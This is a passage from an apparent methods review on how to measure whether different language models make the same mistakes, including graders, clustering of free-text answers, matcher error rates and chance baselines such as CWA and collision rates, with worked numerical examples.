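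Giving the grader a reference answer greatly reduces this risk, because the grader no longer has to rely on its own belief about what is correct. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Scout or Qwen3-4B favoured its own answers when it served as a matcher, and the three produced nearly the same rankings. Similar rankings are a weak test for measuring shared errors, however, because two matchers could rank the models identically and still mark different answers wrong. The researchers also did not test whether a model could pass by being vague or by listing several answers. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. For shared errors, the most useful check would be to have people review a sample of the cases where the grader marked both models wrong.

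### Correlating graded scores

When a task calls for a score on a scale, a researcher can avoid the cut-off. They subtract the correct score from each model's score on each question to get a residual, then correlate the two models' residuals across questions. A high correlation means the models tend to be too generous on the same questions and too harsh on the same questions. This method requires no list of possible answers and no decision about whether two wrong answers match.

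Kim and colleagues used this method on résumés, having 20 models rate from 1 to 10 how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations and treated their own ratings as correct, although they acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. The residuals of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

This correlation includes everything that affects both residuals on the same question. If the two residuals vary equally, and the models are otherwise independent, it is

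correlation = V_shared / (V_shared + V_own)

where V_shared is the variance of the part that the residuals have in common, and V_own is the variance of the part specific to each model.

Mistakes in the human rating affect both models' residuals. If a person rates a résumé two points too low, both residuals are two points too high. If human and model errors vary equally, two independent models will have a residual correlation of 0.5. Human errors alone would produce a correlation of 0.65 if their variance were almost twice that of each model's errors. Human error may therefore account for part of the result, but Kim and colleagues' data do not show how much.

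Question difficulty has a similar effect when the scores measure answer quality. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with an average score of 0.9, and half are hard, with an average of 0.3. Suppose also that two models' scores vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and each model's own variance is 0.2² = 0.04, so the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.09 / 0.13 = 0.69, only because both models tend to score lower on the hard questions.

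For the résumés, the equivalent of difficulty is a feature that misleads most models in the same direction, such as an impressive job title with little relevant experience. Kim and colleagues did not adjust for this. One remedy is to subtract the other models' average residual on each question before calculating the correlation. The result can show which pairs are unusually similar, but not how much all the models fail together. A baseline that includes tempting wrong answers has the same limitation.

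### Questions without wrong answers

Shared error has no meaning for a question that has no wrong answers. If two models recommend the same film for a rainy evening, they agree, but neither has made an error. The same applies to the "oak" answers in *The One-Word Census*.

A dataset can contain reference answers to questions of this kind. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from AskReddit, a forum where people ask others for opinions and experiences. The reference answer to each question is a summary of the replies, meant to capture the main perspectives in the discussion. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models evaluated, wrote the summaries. A model that offers another perspective has not made an error, even if it contradicts the summary.

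A separate model checked whether each answer followed from the summary or contradicted it, and found neither in 86–90% of cases, so most answers could not be called right or wrong by this standard. Krishnappa and colleagues also scored how close each answer was in meaning to the summary, and correlated these scores between models across 11,515 questions. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. They show that some pairs of models tend to come close to the summary on the same questions, but not that the models share mistakes.

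Treating the reference as the only correct answer would not solve the problem. Almost no answers would match it, so both models' accuracies, and with them the chance baseline in the free-text version of CAPA, would be close to zero. Almost every answer pair would also contain an error. CAPA and CWA would then measure only how often the two models gave the same answer, and this raw agreement would look like a measure of shared failure.

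Many tasks fall between these cases. A poem has no correct text, but it can break a length requirement, and an opinion can rest on a false claim. Researchers can compare two models' errors on those points without judging the rest. Translations, summaries and programs can also contain errors, but they have too many good answers for a reference to list. Chandak and colleagues suggest grading such work with a list of criteria or, for code, by running the program. Tests can show that two programs both fail, but not whether the same mistake caused both failures.

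## When do two free-text answers count as the same answer?

Two free-text answers count as the same when a matcher, which may be a fixed rule or a language model, classifies them as differing only in wording. Correct answers usually need no separate comparison, because two answers that match the same reference also match each other. Wrong answers don't match a reference, so the matcher has to compare them directly, and the results determine how many errors two models appear to share.

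Researchers usually sort the answers to a question into answer clusters, which are sets of differently worded answers that they treat as the same. Most clustering methods come from research on uncertainty, where the answers are repeated samples from one model and disagreement among them suggests that the model may be wrong. Studies of shared errors instead compare answers from different models, and the pairs that matter most are those in which both answers are wrong.

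### Kinds of matcher

The simplest matcher is string normalisation. A program removes differences in capitalisation, punctuation and number formatting, then checks whether the texts are identical. Althoubi (2026) used this approach in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* to measure how often a model's wrong answers coincide, comparing values on mathematics problems and letters on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi first had to remove responses without a usable answer, because including them made one model appear to give 20 different answers on a test with four options.

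Normalisation works well for numbers but poorly for names and sentences. For example, "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" are still different strings after normalisation. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) instead compares meanings using entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers count as the same if each entails the other.

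The matcher reads both answers together with the question. "Paris" on its own is not a claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead asked GPT-3.5 whether one answer entailed the other, once in each direction.

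A language model can also judge whether two answers are the same. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a prompt for checking whether two answers "give the same answer to the question", and uses the model's probability of replying yes as a score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) lists all the answers in one prompt and has the model give each a cluster number. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore hedges, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" goes in the same cluster as the other Paris answers.

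In one comparison, entailment and direct clustering by embeddings matched human labels similarly well. For *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), McCabe, Melamed and colleagues had a person sort GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions. On questions where the answers fell into more than one cluster, a small entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of answer pairs, GPT-4o-mini prompted to judge entailment on 84%, and the best embedding method on 82%. All the answers came from one model, and each question had several right answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well these methods would group mistakes by different models.

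### Greedy clustering step by step

Kuhn and colleagues introduced clustering to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. Their algorithm is greedy, which means that it places the answers one at a time and never revises an earlier decision:

1. The first answer starts a cluster.
2. The matcher compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster.
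3. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that cluster.
4. If it matches none of the clusters, it starts its own.

Suppose that the question is "When did Ghana become independent?", where the correct answer is 1957, and that a researcher has collected six answers.

| Answer | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | – | Starts cluster A |
| Ghana became independent in 1957 | 1957 | Joins A |
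| 1947 | 1957 | Starts cluster B |
| The late 1940s | 1957, 1947 | Starts cluster C |
| It was in 1947 | 1957, 1947 | Joins B |
| 1949 | 1957, 1947, the late 1940s | Starts cluster D |

"The late 1940s" does not belong in cluster B because the entailment holds in only one direction. If Ghana became independent in 1947, it did so in the late 1940s, but the late 1940s could also mean 1948 or 1949.

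The algorithm made nine comparisons instead of the 15 needed to check every pair, because it compares each new answer with at most one member of each cluster. Farquhar and colleagues justify this on the grounds that sameness of meaning is transitive, so if one answer means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, the first must mean the same as the third.

### When pairwise verdicts conflict

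Real matchers are not always transitive. For example, a looser matcher might accept "the late 1940s" as the same answer as both "1947" and "1949", but treat "1947" and "1949" as different. The greedy algorithm then gives one of three different results, depending on which answer comes first.

| Order of processing | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 1947, the late 1940s, 1949 | {1947, the late 1940s} and {1949} |
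| 1949, the late 1940s, 1947 | {1949, the late 1940s} and {1947} |
| The late 1940s, 1947, 1949 | {the late 1940s, 1947, 1949} |

If one model answered "1947" and another answered "1949", they share a wrong answer only in the last row. Whether their answers match depends on a vague answer that neither model gave. Numerical tolerances cause the same problem. Under a rule that accepts differences of up to 1%, 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 does not match 101.8.

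Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may depend on the order in which answers are compared. They found no noticeable problem in practice, because most of the answers they inspected were clearly the same or clearly different. But their questions mostly had short factual answers, and the matcher's judgments could be inconsistent more often with vague or partly overlapping answers.

The procedure in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* always starts with the most probable answer, which makes the clusters reproducible, though they still depend on the chosen order. Asking a language model to assign cluster numbers to all the answers at once guarantees a consistent grouping, since each answer gets exactly one number, but whether two answers get the same number could still depend on the other answers on the list.

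A study of two models can avoid clusters. In the 100-question example, both models are wrong on 20 questions, so 20 direct comparisons are enough. Estimating a collision rate from many models takes far more comparisons, because 50 wrong answers to a single question form 1,225 pairs. A researcher may therefore use clusters for the chance baseline. If the two models are still compared directly, the observed agreement and chance agreement in the kappa form will use different definitions of "the same answer".

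### How fine should the clusters be?

Even with a perfectly consistent matcher, someone has to choose how precisely answers must match. Whether "1947" and "the late 1940s" count as the same answer depends on what the comparison is for. Two-way entailment always treats them as different, because "1947" is more specific.

The entailment test is often too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model several times when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Their algorithm put answers of 1998 and 1 October 1998 in separate clusters, which made the model look uncertain. They concede that the difference probably did not matter in that context. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives another case, in which two accurate descriptions of heating ice failed the test because they presented the information in a different order.

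With embeddings, the researcher sets the level of detail by choosing a number. One method in the comparison by McCabe and colleagues grouped answers whose vectors lay within a chosen distance of each other. When that distance rose from 0.05 to 0.15, agreement with the human labels fell from 82% to 66% of answer pairs on questions with more than one cluster.

The choice of matching rule can change the number of shared errors even if every grade stays the same. In the 100-question example, if a coarser rule also matched four pairs of wrong answers such as "1947" and "the late 1940s", the number of matching wrong answers would rise from 10 to 14.

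| | Finer rule | Coarser rule | Coarser rule, collision rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Observed agreement | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Chance baseline | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.392 |
| Kappa form | 0.14 / 0.64 = 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.64 = 0.28 | 0.148 / 0.608 = 0.24 |
| CWA | 10 / 60 = 0.17 | 14 / 60 = 0.23 | 14 / 60 = 0.23 |

With a collision rate of zero, the coarser rule raises the kappa form from 0.22 to 0.28, although the models have not changed. Part of that increase is an artefact, because a coarser rule also makes unrelated models match more often. If it raised their collision rate from zero to 0.2, the kappa form would be 0.24. A chance baseline must therefore use the same matcher, at the same level of detail, as the agreement it corrects.

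Researchers can also report results at more than one level of strictness. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* does something similar by collecting yes-or-no verdicts from several adapters, small sets of extra weights that each produce a variant of one model. A cautious reading of the verdicts gives a finer grouping, and a generous reading gives a coarser one. If two models look unusually similar under both groupings, the finding does not depend on a few borderline matches.

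### Why wrong answers are harder to cluster

A reference answer determines how detailed a response must be as well as whether it is correct. If the reference answer is "1957", the response needs only the year. Yotkova and colleagues mention earlier work that provides reference answers at several levels of specificity, so that a vague but accurate answer can still earn credit. Writing such references for wrong answers would require predicting every mistake.

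One workaround is to compare answers at the reference answer's level of detail. If the reference is a year, two wrong answers match when they name the same year, so "1947" and "the late 1940s" don't match. This works for dates, quantities and names, but explanations are harder. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model about the function of the protein STARD10, which transports lipids. One answer said it negatively regulates the mTOR signalling pathway, and another said it negatively regulates a process in cell division. Both answers wrongly call the protein a negative regulator, but they differ on what it regulates. A researcher could count one shared error or two separate ones, and the reference doesn't support either choice.

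Common checks of clustering quality overlook mistakes in how wrong answers are grouped. For example, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* counts how often a cluster contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that does not, so its check cannot detect two different wrong answers in the same cluster, or one wrong answer split across two clusters.

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 generated answers for each of two question sets and found that their entailment matcher was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. When they made the model sample much more randomly, accuracy on 100 hand-checked verdicts fell to 61%, because many answers were nonsensical mixtures of words from the source passage. Ordinary mistakes are more coherent than these answers, but the drop suggests that accuracy on well-formed answers may not carry over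 to poor ones. Farquhar and colleagues advise care when comparing the meanings of texts from very different models.

### Training a matcher on factual equivalence

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that answers should be clustered by whether they state the same fact in reply to the question. In their view, existing matchers measure the wrong thing, because entailment models test whether one text implies another and general embedding models measure overall similarity of topic and wording.

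They trained an encoder, a model that turns a question and an answer into a vector, to capture this relation. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions, and a larger model graded every answer against the reference. From the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong answer, they drew triplets consisting of a right answer a, another right answer r and a wrong answer w. The training loss for a triplet is

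loss = max(0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, r) + 0.2)

where sim is the cosine between two vectors. The loss reaches zero once the two right answers are closer to each other than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. Since all three answers concern the same question, their topic is no help in telling them apart, and the encoder has to rely on the stated fact.

Hoche and colleagues compared the matchers on pairs where the correct verdict was known. The table shows average similarities on a scale where 1 means the two answers are the same.

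| Pair of answers | Correct verdict | Entailment | General embeddings | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest right answers | Same | 0.29 | – | 0.80 |
| Right answer as a sentence and the bare reference | Same | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Different | – | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The first row is a particular concern when comparing models. If an entailment matcher often separates a brief answer from a long one, two terse models will match each other more often than a terse model matches a verbose one. Models from one developer tend to write in a similar style, so they could appear to share more mistakes only because the matcher detects their equivalent answers more reliably.

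The trained encoder does better on all three kinds of pair, but the margins are still narrow. For clustering, Hoche and colleagues count two answers as the same if their similarity is above 0.5. Pairs with a changed fact average 0.45, so some of them probably exceed that cut-off. A cut-off of 0.7 worked better in their uncertainty tests, but pairs of a sentence and a bare reference average 0.57, so a typical one would then count as different. The pairs also came from the same question collection and language model as the training data, which favours the encoder.

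Hoche and colleagues' results on other models and questions are more persuasive. They put the encoder into existing uncertainty methods and used AUROC to measure how well the resulting scores separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Replacing entailment with the encoder raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73, and using the encoder in a method based on general embeddings raised that method's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. It was also about 30 times faster than entailment because it processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

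Measuring shared errors also requires the encoder to recognise when two wrong answers match, and there is little evidence that it can. Hoche and colleagues deliberately left all pairs of wrong answers out of the triplets, because two answers can be wrong in different ways, and treating them as equivalent would teach the encoder to merge distinct mistakes. They argue that the encoder learns to recognise whether answers are the same in general, rather than whether they are true, and should therefore handle wrong answers just as well.

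The only test of this is a single pair of sentences. "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France" have a similarity of 0.980, almost the same as the 0.975 for the equivalent sentences about Paris. The two Madrid sentences use the same words in a different order, so nearly any matcher would group them. Separating "Madrid" from "Rome" is harder. Training pushes both away from "Paris" but never rewards the encoder for separating them from each other, so they could end up close together.

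The uncertainty results make it unlikely that the encoder merges all wrong answers into one cluster. If it did, a model that gave a different wrong answer every time would look certain, and the scores would flag its errors poorly. But a matcher could wrongly merge one pair in ten and still improve uncertainty scores, while considerably inflating the number of shared errors.

### Checking a matcher on pairs of wrong answers

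The direct way to find out is to have people label pairs of wrong answers from different models. A useful check has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of wrong answers to the same question, including pairs from related models and from unrelated ones.
2. Fix the level of detail in advance, with written examples of answers that should and should not match.
3. Show each question and pair of answers to at least two people, hiding the names of the models and the matcher's verdict, and measure how often the people agree.
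4. Report separately how often the matcher misses a true match and how often it matches different answers.

Hiding the model names matters because someone who knows that two answers came from models in the same family may expect them to agree. Measuring error rates separately for matching and different pairs matters because most pairs of wrong answers may be different. If only 5% match, a matcher that always answers "different" is 95% accurate but finds no shared errors.

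Missed matches cause most of the measurement error when true matches are common, and false matches cause most of it when true matches are rare. Suppose a matcher misses 20% of true matches and wrongly matches 5% of different answers. In the 100-question example, 10 of the 20 pairs of wrong answers truly match. On average, the matcher finds 8 of them and adds 0.5 false matches, for a total of 8.5 instead of 10. If unrelated models have a true collision rate of 2%, the same matcher gives a rate of 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

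If both error rates are known, a standard correction for imperfect tests recovers the true share on average:

true share = (reported share − false-match rate) / (1 − false-match rate − missed-match rate)

For the 8.5 reported matches among 20 pairs, this gives (0.425 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.50, or 10 matches. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. A false-match rate of 5%, estimated from 200 pairs of truly different answers, has a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. If true matches are so rare that a random sample contains only a handful, researchers can label extra pairs that the matcher called the same, as long as they weight the results to reflect how common such pairs are.

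The matcher's error rates also need to hold for the models being compared. Suppose that two related models share 10 wrong answers, as do two unrelated models with different writing styles, and that the matcher misses 10% of the matches for the related pair but 40% for the unrelated pair. Ignoring false matches, it would report nine shared errors for the related pair and six for the unrelated pair. Correcting both counts with a single average error rate would not remove this difference, so the rates for related and unrelated models should be reported separately.

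## What can replace chance agreement for short answers?

The most developed replacement estimates how often two unrelated models would make the same mistake on a question by measuring how often other models' wrong answers to it match. A researcher must first grade the short answers and cluster the wrong ones. Researchers have also shuffled answers between questions and assigned fixed rates, and they could collect wrong answers from people.

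### Correlated wrong-answer agreement

Tieman and Markou measure shared failure with CWA. Among answer pairs with at least one error, CWA is the fraction in which both models give the same wrong answer. They leave out pairs in which both models are right because those contain no failure for a second model to catch. In the 100-question example, CWA is 10/60, or 0.17.

If the models answer each question several times, every answer from one model forms a pair with every answer from the other. Tieman and Markou collected five answers per question, giving up to 25 pairs. Suppose one model dates Ghana's independence to 1947 three times, to 1949 once and to the correct year once, while the other answers 1947 twice and is right three times. Six pairs (3 × 2) share a wrong answer and three (1 × 3) are both right, which leaves 22 pairs with at least one wrong answer. The question therefore adds 6 to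 the numerator and 22 to the denominator. CWA sums these counts over all questions before dividing.

The chance baseline follows from the two models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. If the models fail independently, both are wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the questions, and at least one is wrong on p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Dividing one by the other gives the probability that both are wrong when at least one is. Their wrong answers must also match, which happens at the collision rate h. The baseline is therefore

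expected CWA = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The corrected value has the kappa form, (CWA − expected CWA) / (1 − expected CWA). In the example, each model is wrong on 40% of questions, so the fraction is 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25.

| Collision rate | Baseline | Corrected CWA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 0.167 / 1 = 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.142 / 0.975 = 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.042 / 0.875 = 0.05 |

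The formula does not use the number of possible answers, so it also works for numeric answers, where Tieman and Markou consider CAPA undefined. Their ten benchmarks include GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On eight of the ten, the baseline was between 0.02 and 0.10. With baselines this low, dividing by 1 − expected CWA changes little, and subtracting the baseline alone ranks the model pairs in almost the same order as the full formula does.

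### Estimating the collision rate from other models

Tieman and Markou estimate the collision rate separately for each pair of models:

1. They set aside the two models under comparison.
2. For each question on which both of those models gave a wrong answer at least once, they collect the wrong answers of all the remaining models.
3. They calculate the probability that two of these answers, drawn at random, are the same.
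4. They average this probability over the questions and use the result as h.

If a question has B wrong answers in total and b of them fall in a given cluster, the probability in step 3 is

h for one question = sum over clusters of b(b − 1) / (B(B − 1))

For example, ten wrong answers in clusters of six, three and one give (30 + 6 + 0) / 90 = 0.4. Subtracting 1 from each count excludes pairs that match an answer with itself.

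Excluding the two models being compared from the collision rate matters most when there are few other models. Suppose three other models give three different wrong answers, while the two being compared both give the same fourth answer. The collision rate is 0 without the pair and 2/20 = 0.1 with it, so including the pair would partly cancel the agreement that the researcher wants to measure.

The formula can set the baseline too high on questions that most models get right, which are the questions where a shared mistake is most distinctive. It counts every pair of wrong answers, including pairs from the same model, and a model often repeats its own mistakes. If 36 other models each give five wrong answers, only about 2% of the pairs match two answers from the same model. If only two of them fail, the figure is 44%, and if only one fails, it is 100%. Counting only pairs of answers from different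 models would fix this.

### Failing on the same questions

With a collision rate of 0.5, the corrected value in the example is 0.05. It is above 0 even though the two models' wrong answers match at exactly the collision rate, on 10 of the 20 questions that both got wrong. This is because independent models with the same error rates would both fail on 16 questions, not 20.

Some of this excess may reflect question difficulty, because the baseline uses one error rate per model for the whole test. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of the easy half of a test and 70% of the hard half, and that they fail independently within each half. Both fail on 25% of all questions, and at least one fails on 55%. If half of their shared failures have matching answers, CWA is 0.125 / 0.55 = 0.23. The baseline is still 0.125, so the corrected value is 0.12, even though the models' failures are related only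 through question difficulty.

A researcher could estimate each question's error rate from the other models, as Tieman and Markou estimate its collision rate. That would remove the effect of difficulty, but also the effect of any real weakness that all the models share on those questions.

A difference in accuracy between two models also limits the score. If one model is wrong on 40 questions and the other on 10, CWA cannot exceed 10/40 = 0.25, even if the first model shares all 10 of the second model's errors. Comparisons between pairs therefore need to account for accuracy. When Tieman and Markou tested what predicts shared failure, they controlled for each pair's average accuracy and the difference in accuracy between the two models.

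### Blind spots that every model shares

The main objection to this baseline is that it can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose two models, each with 60% accuracy, are both wrong on 16 of 100 questions, and exactly one of them is wrong on another 48. Whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, as does every other model that gets the question wrong. CWA is 16/64 = 0.25. The collision rate is 1, so the baseline is also 0.25 and the corrected value is 0. The two models therefore look independent, even though comparing their answers would never expose an error they both made.

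*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that all 30 of the models it tested missed the same 362 trivia questions, or 4.2% of its dataset. The share was 7.2% for programming, 6.2% for music, 0.6% for history and zero for mathematics. These figures do not show whether the models gave the same wrong answers. Matches seem likely on questions such as the colour of the label on the Belgian beer Delirium Tremens, because there are few colours to guess. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D to a GPQA question whose recorded answer was B. Either the four models share a misconception or the answer key is wrong.

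The objection applies to some blind spots more than others. If all models give the same wrong answers to the same 40 questions and get the other 60 right, any two of them have a CWA of 1, and correcting for their baseline of 0.25 leaves it at 1. The correction removes agreement that comes from a tempting wrong answer, but keeps agreement that comes from a tendency to fail on the same questions.

The corrected value therefore measures how much two models' shared errors exceed those of a chosen population, and it depends on which models are in that population. Suppose ten unrelated models each give one wrong answer to a question. Two answer 1947 and the other eight each give a unique answer, so the collision rate is 2/90, or 0.02. Adding five versions of a single model that all answer 1947 raises the rate to 42/210, or 0.20. If the same happened on every question, the corrected value in the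 100-question example would fall from 0.16 to 0.12, although the two models being compared had not changed.

One unusual model can dominate a result. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. The largest was a preference for particular answer letters, most of which disappeared without one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali linked part of what remained to two pairs of near-duplicate models. A study that uses a population baseline should therefore list its models and repeat the calculation, leaving out each model family in turn. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their results depend on the models they evaluated.

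The best reply to the objection is that raw and corrected CWA have different uses. Someone deciding whether to trust two models' agreement needs the raw counts. In the 100-question example, the models agree on 50 questions and are wrong on 10 of those, so one agreement in five is an error, regardless of how other models answer. The corrected value is suited to comparing pairs of models.

The two measures can rank pairs differently. For example, one pair might be tested on history, where the collision rate is 0.5, and another on mathematics, where it is 0. All four models are wrong on 40% of their questions. If the history pair has a CWA of 0.17 and the mathematics pair has 0.10, the corrected values are 0.05 and 0.10. The history models repeat each other's errors more often, but the mathematics models exceed what other models would share on the same test by a larger margin. A study should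 report both values and the collision rate so that readers can see how much the correction lowered the CWA.

### Shuffling answers between questions

Another approach needs only the two models being compared. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffles the models' wrong answer letters across the questions that both got wrong, and uses the rate at which the letters still match as the baseline.

| GPT-4.1 compared with | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Observed rate | Rate after shuffling |
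|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Shuffling works for letters because the same four letters recur on every question, so the baseline captures any letter preference the models share. In a separate test, two GPT-4.1 models chose D only about 15% of the time, even after the researcher randomly reordered the answer options.

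Even for letters, an unrestricted shuffle sets the baseline slightly too low, because it can move a model's wrong answer of C to a question where C is correct. If models have no letter preferences, two shuffled letters match a quarter of the time, but two independent wrong choices on the same four-option question match a third of the time. Raising the baseline by that much would not explain the rates of 0.67 and 0.71 in the table, but it would weaken the result for Claude Opus, which is already not statistically significant.

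Shuffling free-text answers removes nearly all the agreement it should estimate. In the 100-question example, suppose that no two of the 20 questions both models miss share a wrong answer. A shuffled answer can then match only if it returns to its own question, which has a probability of 1 in 20. Ten of the questions have matching answers, so a shuffle produces half a match on average, a rate of 0.5/20 = 2.5%. With 200 such questions, the rate would be 0.25%. These rates would be almost as low even if every other model made the same ten mistakes, so shuffling is practically the same as assuming a collision rate of zero.

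Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured an example of this collapse in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They studied repeated answers from a single model, so their results concern the choice of baseline, not errors shared between models. Using data from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, they took batches in which a model answered one question 50 times and its most common answer was wrong. Their index is the share of answers in a batch that match the most common one, divided by the share each wrong answer would get if errors were spread evenly.

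For GPT-4.1 on AIME, the index was 6.26. Zhang and colleagues then simulated independent answers under different assumptions about which wrong answers the model prefers:

| Assumption in the simulation | Index |
|---|---|
| The model has particular preferences on each question | 4.26 |
| The model spreads its wrong answers evenly | 2.13 |
| The model has the same average preferences on all questions | 1.01 |

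Averaging preferences over all questions has the same flaw as shuffling, because it dilutes each question's popular wrong answers with answers to other questions. On GPQA, where the answers are letters, averaging gave slightly higher values than an even spread because it captured the models' letter preferences. Tieman and Markou also calculated a baseline that pools all questions, but only as a negative control that they did not expect to work.

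Preferences on each question still explained only 59–78% of the index on AIME across the GPT-4.1 models. The data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, and differences between batches were more than large enough to account for the gap. When Zhang and colleagues ran five open-weight models with one fixed prompt, preferences on each question explained nearly all the agreement. Both the models and the prompts differed, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. It is still a good reason to estimate a collision rate from answers to the same prompt the two compared models received. Otherwise, agreement caused by the prompt could look like similarity between the models.

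### Assigning a chance rate of one half

A fixed chance rate is simpler still. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether ten models apply concepts consistently. In one test, a model writes an example of a concept and then judges whether that example is valid. The score is how often the judgement fits the original instruction. Ten of the twelve tests end in a yes-or-no verdict, and Mancoridis and Hitzig give each a chance rate of one half. The other two are multiple choice, with chance rates of one quarter and one fifth.

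This rescaling puts tests with different formats on a common scale. An average raw score of 0.94 for valid examples becomes 0.89. On the hardest test, where a model assesses its own incomplete explanation, 0.46 becomes −0.08. But a chance rate of one half assumes a judge that guesses at random. A judge that approves everything would get a perfect score on any test where approval counts as consistent, without applying the concept.

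A collision rate of one half is a poor choice for comparing two models' wrong answers. Unrelated mistakes don't match half the time just because a matcher has two possible verdicts, "same" and "different". The rate depends on the question. Two wrong guesses at a protein's function may almost never match, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, because only one wrong answer exists. In the 100-question example, a collision rate of 0.5 reduces corrected CWA from 0.17 to 0.05, so choosing it only because the matcher has two possible outputs would make the two models look nearly unrelated without good reason.

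### Wrong answers proposed by models

A researcher without access to many models could ask a few to propose plausible wrong answers to each question, then calculate how often the proposals match. No published study appears to have used this match rate as the baseline for shared errors, but related experiments suggest what the result would be.

The baseline would depend heavily on how the researcher asks the model for wrong answers. If the model lists ten and the researcher treats them as equally likely, the collision rate is 0.1. If it lists three, the rate is 0.33. With equal weighting, the baseline depends only on the length of the list, and the list does not show which mistakes are common.

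*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that the valid answers a model lists can be a poor guide to the answers it actually gives. The researchers asked 16 models and a group of people open questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. When asked directly, two different models gave the same answer 37% of the time, and two people did so 14% of the time. The researchers then had each model write a list of up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random. With this method, different models agreed only 4% of the time. The models could list many valid answers, but when asked directly they mostly gave only a few of them.

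These rates show how much the source could change a result, but they don't estimate how often mistakes match, because none of these answers was wrong. The last column applies each rate to the 100-question example.

| Source of the answers | Share that match | Corrected CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices from different models' lists | 4% | 0.16 |
| People answering directly | 14% | 0.14 |
| Different models answering directly | 37% | 0.08 |

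Asking each model for its single most tempting wrong answer would avoid the problem of list length. These answers might still differ from the mistakes models make when asked for the correct answer, so a researcher would need to check them against real errors.

Research on writing multiple-choice tests offers a partial check. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark on young children's nonverbal social behaviour, has 896 questions, each with one wrong option written by a human expert and two by a language model. The 17 models tested chose the human-written option in 22.1% of their 7,645 errors and each model-written option in about 39%. An even spread would have been a third each, so the model-written options better predicted the models' mistakes. However, every model saw all the options, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have given the same wrong answers without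 seeing them.

*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options written by different models resembled one another but were generally unlike those written by people. Options from Qwen models were especially similar to one another, so a collision rate based on one family's proposed wrong answers would probably be too high for unrelated models. The overlap was greatest on SciQ, a public set of science questions, perhaps because its questions have fewer plausible wrong answers. This is another reason to estimate the rate separately for each question.

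### Wrong answers from people

The rate at which people give the same wrong answer could serve as a baseline that does not depend on other models. This rate would include mistakes that people and models both make because a question is ambiguous. If all models have learned a misconception that people rarely hold, a match on it would count as excess agreement. A human baseline would therefore reveal some shared errors that a baseline built from models would treat as expected agreement.

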